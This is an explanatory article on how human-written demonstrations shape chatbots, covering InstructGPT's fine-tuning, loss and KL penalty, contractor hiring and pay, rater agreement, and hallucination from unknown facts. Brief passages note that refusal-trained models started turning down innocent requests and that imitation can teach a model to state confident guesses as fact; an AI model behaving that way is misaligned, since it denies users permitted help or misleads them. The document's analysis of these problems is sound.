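# Human-written example answers in chatbot training: how demonstrations of correct answers and refusals shape behaviour

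## How example answers turn a text predictor into a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. The base model takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After training on enough web pages, books and computer code, a base model can continue almost any kind of document, but it doesn't reliably answer people's questions.

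Developers use demonstrations to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a complete answer for the model to imitate. For the first chatbots, paid contractors wrote many of these answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on demonstrations, raising the probability it gives to the demonstrated answers. Preference training usually follows and uses judgements about which of several answers is better.

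The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it at OpenAI from the company's base model, GPT-3, and described their method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Much of that method is still in use, although the models themselves are obsolete.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?" This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on training with human feedback. The continuation is a sensible prediction, because many web pages are quizzes and worksheets in which one question follows another.

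GPT-3 did this often enough to annoy paying customers. Fortune (2022) reported that a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back similar phrases. Ouyang and colleagues printed odder samples. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of further questions, including "How can I get away with murder?" When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it gave four multiple-choice options and stopped.

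The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, and they note that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time, so it could already do some of the work, though unreliably. Customers worked around this by putting a few example questions and answers before their own question, which made another answer the most likely continuation. This technique is called few-shot prompting, and it is the fair comparison for fine-tuning below.

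Some newer base models already answer questions before they are trained on demonstrations. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models 500 mathematics questions with no added formatting, and had another model judge whether each reply was an answer or a continuation. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data already contained questions joined to their answers. Even DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on some web pages that held a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). GPT-3 was trained before ChatGPT existed, so its data had no ChatGPT answers. Pretraining text now contains some of what demonstrations had to teach in 2022.

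### Three demonstrations

In one factual example from the InstructGPT data, a contractor answered a request for a simple explanation of the "anxiety lump" people feel in the chest under stress. The contractor wrote in two sentences that muscular tension keeps the glottis open to maximise airflow, and that the vagus nerve signals the organs to pump blood faster, stop digesting and produce stress hormones. GPT-3's response to the same prompt began with a promise of a full and complete answer, then turned into a self-help article with section headings. The contractor's demonstration gives the model an example of a short, direct answer as well as some physiology.

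Ouyang and colleagues printed no demonstration that consists of code, so here is an invented one. The prompt asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list and copes with an empty list. The answer is:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return None
    return max(numbers)
```

A careful demonstrator would add a sentence explaining that the function checks for an empty list because `max` raises an error on one.

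The refusal also has to be invented. For the shoplifting question, it might read: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Taking goods without paying is theft, and shop staff can get hurt trying to stop it. If you are short of food, a local food bank may be able to help today." The first sentence is the refusal statement, and the explanation after it is the rationale. InstructGPT, however, answered the question with tips. Its developers had told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the model, called reliable refusal an open research problem.

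A template now wraps each demonstration in special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and where the assistant's reply begins and ends. The model learns to end its replies from the closing marker. The RLHF Book includes an exercise in which readers train a base model with about a billion parameters on human-written demonstrations and print its replies every 50 steps. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops.

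### The loss

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The SFT loss for one demonstration is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each position in the demonstrator's answer, the model takes the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the answer as input and assigns a probability p to the token the demonstrator wrote next. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithm of p over all positions.

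Before training, the model might give the first token of the refusal above a probability of 0.05, because most text that follows such a question does not begin with an apology. The loss on that token is then −log 0.05, or 3.00. If training raises the probability to 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the token has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks from 0.95 to 0.10. This gradient is therefore largest when the model gives the demonstrated token a low probability.

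The losses for successive tokens add because their probabilities multiply. If the next two tokens have probabilities 0.40 and 0.80, their losses are 0.92 and 0.22, and the total for all three tokens is 4.14. That is the negative logarithm of 0.016, the model's probability of producing all three in a row. Almost three quarters of the loss comes from the first token, where the reply turns towards refusing, because the rest of the apology is easy to predict once it has begun.

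This is the same loss as in pretraining, except that developers usually set it to zero on the prompt's tokens, a step they call masking. The model still reads the prompt, since every probability in the formula depends on x, but it gets no training in writing prompts. Developers do this partly because prompt tokens can far outnumber answer tokens. As Raschka points out, with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 answer tokens, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss would concern the prompt. In the InstructGPT data, which were nearly as lopsided, contractor-written prompts averaged 437 tokens and the demonstrations for them 38. Without masking, fine-tuning would mostly train the model to write the user's side of the conversation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches masking as the normal method and adds that loss on the prompt can lead a model to memorise prompts.

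Zero may not be the best weight for the prompt. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 525 models, using five base models, three datasets and different combinations of weights for prompt and answer tokens. The standard setting, zero weight on the prompt and full weight on the answer, never had the best average score. The best settings, which usually put a low or moderate weight on the prompt, beat it by about 6.55% on average.

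These comparisons make the standard loss look worse than it is, because each one compares a single fixed choice with the best of 35 options, picked by its score on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. A fixed choice will rarely come out ahead under those conditions. The gain was under 5% in nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. In the other six it was above 10%, which is harder to attribute to luck. The standard loss seems to be a workable convention that sometimes misses substantial gains.

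### What the loss leaves out

Suppose a demonstration contains the phrase "a large dog", and the model gives "large" a probability of 0.10 and "big" 0.90. The loss on that word is 2.30. If another demonstration names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" 0.10 and "Sydney" 0.90, the loss is also 2.30. The formula doesn't distinguish this factual error from the earlier difference in taste, so SFT copies wording as readily as substance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticises the loss used to train summarisation models for treating made-up facts and the choice between synonyms alike.

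Fine-tuning also copies mistakes in the example answers. The contractor's answer about the anxiety lump attributes effects of the sympathetic nerves to the vagus nerve, which slows the heart and promotes digestion. Another of the five contractor demonstrations that Ouyang and colleagues printed gives jobless claims as 860,000, but the figure in its source passage is 866,000. Five examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but fine-tuning raised the probability of the incorrect tokens along with the correct ones.

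The training also never includes a bad answer marked as bad. When the demonstrated token gains probability, every other token loses some in proportion to what it had. A good phrasing that the demonstrator did not use therefore loses probability by the same rule as a dangerous one.

In the InstructGPT work, loss and answer quality diverged during training. After one pass through the demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples stopped improving and the model began to overfit. Human ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes, so stopping at that point would have produced a worse model. The researchers settled on sixteen passes.

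### Where demonstrations sat in the InstructGPT pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations as the first of three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, so that it could give any answer a score.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO.

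Unlike the SFT data, the training data in step 2 include worse answers labelled as worse. For each pair of ranked answers, the reward model's loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, r is the score, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the other answer, and σ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Stiennon and colleagues had already used this method to train a small model to write summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

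Reinforcement learning can go wrong by finding answers that score well and read badly, since a reward model is reliable only for text resembling what it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

Here π_RL is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π_SFT is its probability under the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning began, and β is 0.02. The average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is usually called the KL penalty. Setting β to either 0 or 2 led to poor human ratings.

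If reinforcement learning makes each token of a 50-token answer three times as probable as the SFT model made it, the penalty is 0.02 × 50 × log 3, or 1.10. To offset that on the reward model's scale, an answer has to be one that contractors would prefer about three times in four. For the refusal whose first token had a probability of 0.05, raising that token alone to 0.90 adds a penalty of only 0.06. The penalty therefore hardly discourages a habit that the SFT model already shows one time in twenty, but it does discourage whole answers that the SFT model would almost never write.

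Reinforcement learning also rewards only what the model produces, so it can't reinforce those answers if they never appear in the samples. Most of the outputs that contractors ranked in step 2 came from models trained on demonstrations. The model used in the penalty was a separate version, trained with two passes over the same people's demonstrations and some pretraining text mixed in. For all these reasons, early examples can have a lasting effect.

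Later experiments support this, with qualifications. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested topics during training. On immigration, SFT on one dataset of real chatbot conversations raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of the shift came in the first tenth of the training. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call this later change minimal, which understates it a little, because PPO still raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20.

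The researchers then built preference data from pairs of answers that took opposite sides. PPO still barely moved the model's stance on immigration, while direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, moved it a long way. Weakening PPO's KL penalty let the model drift further. So the demonstrations' effect lasts when the penalty is strong or when the preference data don't clearly push against it, but developers can deliberately override it.

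### How the models compared, and what they cost

Human judges ranked GPT-3 on its own last. GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the models with preference training came first. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time, and to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

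The comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because most of the test prompts came from people using earlier versions of it and many of the judges had also produced its training data. Ouyang and colleagues checked for both biases by using prompts written for GPT-3 and judges who had produced none of the training data, and the models still ranked in the same order.

Fine-tuning took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. SFT of the largest model took 4.9, about 0.13% of that, and the version with reinforcement learning took 60. OpenAI suggested that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little extra training could hardly teach it much that was new. The small share of compute is weak evidence by itself, since a little training can change behaviour a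 great deal, but it fits with GPT-3 answering the code question half the time before any fine-tuning.

If a base model already has the abilities it needs, a developer might try to skip the demonstrations. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with R1-Zero, training a base model directly with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and keeping to a set format. As Liu and colleagues explain, this kind of training can also drop the KL penalty, because a rule that checks answers stays accurate even when the model's text becomes unusual. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). For its successor, R1, DeepSeek brought back supervised fine-tuning and alternated it with reinforcement learning.

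## Hiring, instructing and checking the people who write the examples

A developer that uses supervised fine-tuning has to find people who can write good answers, tell them what a good answer is, and check what they write. OpenAI described in unusual detail how it did this for InstructGPT. The companies in the market that has since developed for this work are much more secretive, and outsiders know about it mostly from contractors who have talked to journalists.

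### How OpenAI chose its contractors

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which sells training data. Ouyang and colleagues expected some prompts to be toxic, sexual, violent or political, so their four-part screening focused largely on how candidates handled such material.

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and answers. The researchers had flagged the same set themselves, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
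2. Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced answer. The researchers scored each one from 1 to 7 and took the average.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and this question helped it put together a team that covered a broad range.

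The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The researchers treated these as soft limits and used their judgement to make the final choice.

The test was better suited to choosing people to rate answers than to choosing people to write them. Only the third of its four parts tested writing, and it used sensitive prompts, which made up about 1% of the prompts in the demonstration data. No part tested whether a candidate could write working code or get a fact right. The contractor who explained the anxiety lump confused the vagus nerve with the sympathetic nerves, and someone who made that mistake could still have passed all four parts.

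### What the instructions said

New contractors went through onboarding, received written labelling instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. No written instructions cover every prompt, and answers that everyone can read make it less likely that 40 people will each invent their own rules. The researchers also amended the instructions when they turned out to be confusing or inconsistent, so early and late demonstrations did not follow quite the same rules.

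At first the contractors had to write the prompts too, because few customers were sending GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Some prompts were arbitrary tasks, and others followed uses that customers had described when they applied for access. A third kind gave one instruction with several worked cases, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. The researchers could turn K cases into K training examples by asking for the answer to one case each time and showing the other K − 1 in the prompt. Contractors wrote the prompts for 11,295 of the 12,725 training examples. Half of the demonstrations for these prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, which is a line of text or less.

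The instructions called for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the version for the final evaluation, in which contractors judged model outputs. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful output corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should not reply that the reasons are unclear. A harmless output doesn't denigrate groups, promote illegal activity or give bad real-world advice. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

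These qualities conflict when a user asks for something harmful. The rule to put helpfulness first applied only while contractors were producing training data. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness came first for most tasks. A judge could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medicine or law. A contractor faced with the shoplifting question therefore had reason to write tips for the training data, but should have marked those tips down in the final evaluation.

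Ouyang and colleagues say that the evaluation order reflects what they really cared about. They didn't train on it because different applications carry different risks, so a developer might want to adjust what a model refuses, and because a model trained on refusals might start turning down innocent requests. False refusals did become a problem in later chatbots. But because InstructGPT was trained on a different order, its weakness at refusing is poor evidence on whether demonstrations can teach refusal.

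The contractors seem to have been content. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, all agreed that the instructions were clear and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. The other half of the team did not answer and may have been less happy.

### Whom to hire

Researchers can train a team of forty writers, answer its questions and learn whose work needs a second look, but in a team that small each writer's habits make up a larger share of the data. Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence on how much the choice of people matters. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the groups they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, a small drop. However, all five groups came through the same two suppliers, and the test concerned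 ranking, so people who agreed about which answer was better might still have written very different answers.

When Meta built its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023, it found that demonstrations from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. Teams of any size therefore have reason to sample a vendor's work before buying a lot of it.

Developers have also used employees and volunteers instead of contractors. In 2023 more than 5,000 employees of the software company Databricks wrote about 15,000 examples for a model called Dolly. The company knew where the text came from and could release it for commercial use. However, the employees wrote only about three examples each on average, which gave them little practice, and the staff of one software company are an unrepresentative sample of writers. OpenAssistant, a public project of the same year, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers,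 who wrote messages in 35 languages and rated one another's work. Volunteers cost little and will work in languages that a vendor might not cover. But they write about whatever interests them, and a project that depends on their goodwill can't easily screen them with a test. Both projects drew on narrow groups of people, which can affect a model's opinions as well as its skill.

As models have improved, the case for hiring specialists rather than generalists has grown stronger. In 2022, a base model needed examples of polite letters, summaries and apologies, which a good generalist can write. Once models could do this work themselves, another thousand letters from generalists taught them little. Specialists can still correctly answer questions that the model gets wrong. They cost more, and their work is harder to check because the reviewer needs the same expertise.

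### The market for professionals

Mercor, now one of the best-known suppliers, began as a recruitment business. According to Contrary Research, Mercor built an AI interviewer in 2023 that ran 20-minute video assessments, then moved into supplying experts to AI laboratories in 2024 and 2025. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake, which started as a job site for students and graduates. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

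The people who write examples come from a very wide range of occupations. Business Insider (2026) obtained a spreadsheet from an OpenAI project run through Handshake, with 439 rows of jobs that included commercial pilots, music directors and soil scientists. Anyone with the link could read it, along with hundreds of contractors' personal email addresses. The Information reported that music students from the Juilliard School were teaching an OpenAI model to compose, and Bloomberg reported that former investment bankers were teaching one to do junior bankers' work. Both examples are widely repeated, including in Axios' *New gig alert* (2025).

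Screening has become largely automatic. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), which appears to reproduce a Wall Street Journal report, describes Mercor applicants talking to an AI interviewer on video. A small percentage also have to share their screens to show how they work. Successful applicants must install time-tracking software. A contributor to The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, received US$350 for seven or eight hours of onboarding and then joined a group of about 30 on a first project. For InstructGPT, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers read and scored each candidate's sample answers themselves. Automated interviews can screen far more people, but the developer learns less about how each person writes.

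Reported pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, the median was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. A worker on those median terms who also waits eight unpaid hours a week would earn $11.76 an hour for their total time at the computer.

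Neither figure is a good estimate of what a demonstrator earns. An advertised top rate is what a company will offer a scarce expert, with no promise of hours. The union's survey covers all data workers, including people who rate search results, and a union campaigning on pay may attract workers with complaints. Both figures could easily be right, since writing model answers as a lawyer and rating search results are very different jobs within the same industry.

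Rates can also fall from one week to the next. In November 2025, Mercor told thousands of contractors that a large project for Meta was over, then offered them similar work for less, as Business Insider first reported in *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. The rate fell from $21 an hour to $16, a cut of 24%, according to Ngo (2025) in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. The project was video tagging, so its rates are weak evidence of the pay for writing answers, but demonstrators work under the same kind of contract. Workers have since brought at least three class actions against Mercor, arguing that it controls them too closely to treat them as independent contractors.

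Writers lose projects just as suddenly. In a Wired essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler wrote that she was hired for and then dropped from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". These sudden stops happen partly because laboratories buy data in batches. For example, a laboratory that finds its model is weak at chemistry may order a batch of work from chemists, then stop while it tests how the batch changed the model. After that, it may ask for something slightly different, move to another vendor, or decide that it has enough. The vendor often has little warning either, and keeping contractors on call costs it almost nothing.

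Contractors often don't know whose model they are training. Managers refer to "the client" and give projects code names, and contracts forbid workers to discuss their work. Developers have a reason for secrecy, since their orders for data show where their models are weak. Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI in June 2025 raised concern that Meta could learn about its rivals' work. Fortune (2025) then reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, and Reuters reported that Google also planned to leave.

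The secrecy probably makes the examples somewhat worse. InstructGPT's contractors could ask the researchers what they wanted. Contractors who don't know who the client is can't look up its model specification, the developer's document on how its model should behave, so they have to rely on what the vendor passes on. In the union's survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained to do.

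### Which of this work is writing

News reports tend to call all these people "AI trainers", although many never write an answer for a model to imitate. Training uses the work from each of the main tasks differently.

| Task | What the worker produces | Usual use |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, or "golden output" | A complete answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Reasoning trace | The steps that lead to the answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
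| Prompt writing | A question, often one the model fails | Training or testing |
| Rubric | A checklist of what a good answer contains | Scoring the model's answers |
| Rating or ranking | A judgement of existing answers | Preference training |
| Review | A judgement of another worker's output | Quality control |

On some Mercor projects, each worker writes a prompt, the ideal answer and the rubric for grading it, and each set takes several hours. On other projects, a second person writes the answer using the rubric.

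Job titles are a poor guide to the work people do. Fowler was typing rubrics, and the contributor to The Spinoff was writing prompts about images. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a 2025 Guardian article by Varsha Bansal about Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer who took a job as a "writing analyst". Sawyer expected to produce content, but her job was to rate and moderate the output of Google's AI. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes much of what companies want from reporters as editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

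People still write demonstrations. In an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says it fine-tunes on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". OpenAI doesn't give the proportions, so the size of the contractor market isn't a measure of how much human writing goes into a chatbot.

### Measuring agreement

Projects usually check ratings by double labelling, in which two people judge the same item without seeing each other's verdict. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call quite high. The researchers on the earlier summarisation project agreed about 73% of the time.

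A raw percentage is hard to interpret, because two people who guess will also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

Suppose two reviewers each accept or reject the same 100 demonstrations. They both accept 70 and both reject 10. The first reviewer alone accepts another 12, and the second alone accepts the remaining 8. They agree on 80 of the 100, so p_o is 0.80. The first has accepted 82 in all and the second 78. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, both would accept with probability 0.82 × 0.78, or 0.640, and both would reject with probability 0.18 × 0.22, or 0.040. That makes p_e 0.68, and

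κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

Most of the 80% comes from the fact that both reviewers accept nearly everything.

The same problem affects OpenAI's screening test. A candidate who flagged nothing as sensitive would have agreed with the researchers on every harmless item, and so would have met the 75% cutoff if at least three-quarters of the items were harmless.

For the InstructGPT rankings, the simplest assumption is that contractors chose between two answers and favoured each half the time. Chance agreement (p_e) is then 0.50, and 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45, which is higher than in the example above despite the lower percentage. The interface also allowed ties. If each contractor called 10% of pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, chance agreement would be 0.415 and kappa 0.53. Either way, the contractors agreed moderately well, though they gave different verdicts on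 more than a quarter of comparisons.

Screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement between contractors. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, to see whether outsiders would also prefer InstructGPT. Members of this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, almost five points more than the screened contractors, with margins of error of about 1.5 points. The screening test selected people for agreeing with the researchers, which doesn't necessarily make them agree with each other. The two groups may also have judged different material.

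High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two people can share a mistake. Double labelling also doesn't work directly on demonstrations. Two competent people asked to explain the moon landing will write different explanations, and the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong, so a developer needs somebody to judge the writing.

### When the model writes as well as the contractor

Meta's annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers in the demonstrations for Llama 2. To check this work, Meta's researchers took 180 examples and compared the human answers by hand with those from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. Meta concluded that it could move effort from writing demonstrations to rating answers, and went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons.

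The result is influential but imprecise. The researchers wrote "often" instead of giving a percentage, and with a sample of 180, even a percentage near one half would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. They also compared the model with the same workforce it had learned from. A model that imitates a group of writers tends to reproduce their usual standard and may avoid some of their individual slips, so it can match them fairly easily. The result therefore doesn't show that the answers were good, or that better writers would have had nothing to add.

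Meta's conclusion makes financial sense, though. If the model already writes about as well as the people a developer can hire, paying them to write more examples is wasteful. The developer can have them compare answers instead, since people can often recognise the better of two answers when they couldn't have written either. It can also hire writers who know things the model doesn't, which explains much of the demand for lawyers and soil scientists.

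### Contractors who use AI

Contractors may also be tempted to use a model for their work when it writes as well as they do. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media on people who had lost work on OpenAI projects for doing this. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. According to one of these documents, such projects can include more than ten thousand people. Two of the three contractors said that others had been dismissed for using AI. One thought that a large number of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is an impression from inside the project and can't be used to calculate a rate.

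Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. The Lowdown Blog's article also mentions Mercor workers caught using AI to critique AI, and lists catching them as one purpose of the time-tracking software.

When a hired writer submits a model's answer without disclosing it, the answer is labelled as human-written. OpenAI also trains on model-written answers, but a developer that generates an answer itself knows which model wrote it and can filter or discard it later. With an undisclosed answer, the developer has paid an expert's rate for text it could have produced for a fraction of a cent, and the gaps in knowledge that the expert was supposed to fill may remain.

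Cox obtained the rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, and they show how hard it is to detect AI use. The rules ban GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished suspiciously fast, and they should "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell suspected contractors what raised the suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

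Together, these rules leave the decision to a reviewer's sense of style, though each is reasonable alone. A wrongly accused writer can't answer evidence that nobody will show them. One contractor says that when contractors post an example in their chat channels and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. They may be good at spotting AI writing, or they may suspect everyone. A vendor could find out by adding known human and known AI answers to the queue and counting the mistakes.

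It isn't clear how many of these dismissals concerned demonstrations. The document calls the workers under review "evaluators", which suggests that many judged answers. Cox had earlier described Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors rate and critique the replies in real ChatGPT conversations. That work is mostly rating, although AI can easily write critiques.

### Sabotage

A fourth contractor, who had rated outputs for various AI companies, told Cox about doing bad work on purpose, either choosing at random or picking the worst answer. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. The account is anonymous and concerns only rating.

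A rough calculation supports that doubt and suggests that such a rater should be easy to catch. Suppose each honest rater independently picks the better of two answers with probability q. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². To match the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, q has to be about 0.84. Two honest raters who judged the same 50 comparisons would then agree on about 36. An honest rater would agree on about 25 with someone who chose at random, and on about 14 with someone who always picked the answer that looked worse to them. If one rater in a hundred always picked the worse-looking answer, the share of all verdicts that favour the better answer would fall by less than one percentage point.

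This protection works only for ratings, and only if the vendor pays for overlap and looks at the results. When a demonstrator puts a subtle error into a well-written answer, there is no disagreement to count, so the error goes into training unless a reviewer knows the subject well enough to notice it.

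## Writing correct answers and code

A correct demonstration can still teach a bad habit if its writer used a fact that the model hasn't learned. Training then pushes the model to state a fact it can't recall, and the model may learn to produce statements that merely look like facts. On other questions, these statements will often be false. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

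Hiring more knowledgeable writers can make the problem worse, because more of their answers will contain facts that are new to the model.

### Schulman's argument

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave the best-known version of this argument in an April 2023 lecture, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The rough summary that follows is based on The Decoder's account.

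1. Pretraining leaves a model with a store of facts, which Schulman compared to a graph.
2. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use that store, and adds little to it.
3. If a demonstration states a fact that is in the store, the model learns to recall facts and state them.
4. If the fact isn't in the store, the model learns to answer anyway.
5. If a demonstration says "I don't know" about a fact that is in the store, the model learns to withhold what it knows.
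6. The person writing the demonstration can't see what is in the store, and so can't tell which of these lessons they are teaching.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguishes two possibilities at step 4. The model might memorise the new question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might generalise from the example, as developers want it to, in which case it learns to make things up. The same applies when a small model imitates the answers of a larger one that knows more.

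Leo Gao had made a broader version of the argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A model that imitates a better-informed person has to guess the missing information, then act as confidently as someone who had it. If the person is less informed than the model, the model learns to ignore some of the information it has. Gao worried most that nothing in the output marks the guess.

InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than GPT-3, and one reader objected to Goldberg that this seemed to show the opposite. But Ouyang and colleagues measured it on tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt. In those tasks the contractor and the model have the same information, so the result is little evidence about facts recalled from memory.

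### One question, two models

One of Schulman's example questions was what the Star Wars spin-off film about Han Solo is called. The correct answer is "Solo". Suppose a developer trains two models on this demonstration and, to keep the numbers simple, that each possible answer is a single token.

Model A's pretraining data covered the film, and the model gives the correct answer, "Solo", a probability of 0.60. Its loss is 0.51, and training strengthens an association it already has. Model B's pretraining ended before the film was announced. It gives "Solo" a probability of 0.001 and "I don't know" 0.30, with the rest divided among other plausible titles. Its loss is 6.91. The gradient on the correct answer is 0.40 for model A and 0.999 for model B, so the demonstration has a stronger effect on the model that lacks the fact.

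Model B can reduce its loss by memorising the title, which helps with this one question. It can also stop answering "I don't know". If the 0.30 probability of that answer moves to the film titles in proportion to their probabilities, "Solo" rises to 0.0014 and the loss falls by 0.36. This reduction is small, but the same change lowers the loss by 0.36 on every other question where the model starts with similar probabilities. Training on thousands of such questions therefore pushes the model steadily towards guessing.

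If the contractor had written "I don't know", the answer would have suited model B but taught model A to withhold a title it could have given.

| | Demonstration says "Solo" | Demonstration says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, which knows the title | Learns to recall | Learns to withhold |
| Model B, which doesn't | Learns to guess | Learns to admit ignorance |

Developers also reuse demonstrations. An answer that trains one model to guess may be suitable for a later one, if the later model has been trained on more text about the subject.

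### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short factual questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples to find out what it knew, collecting 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

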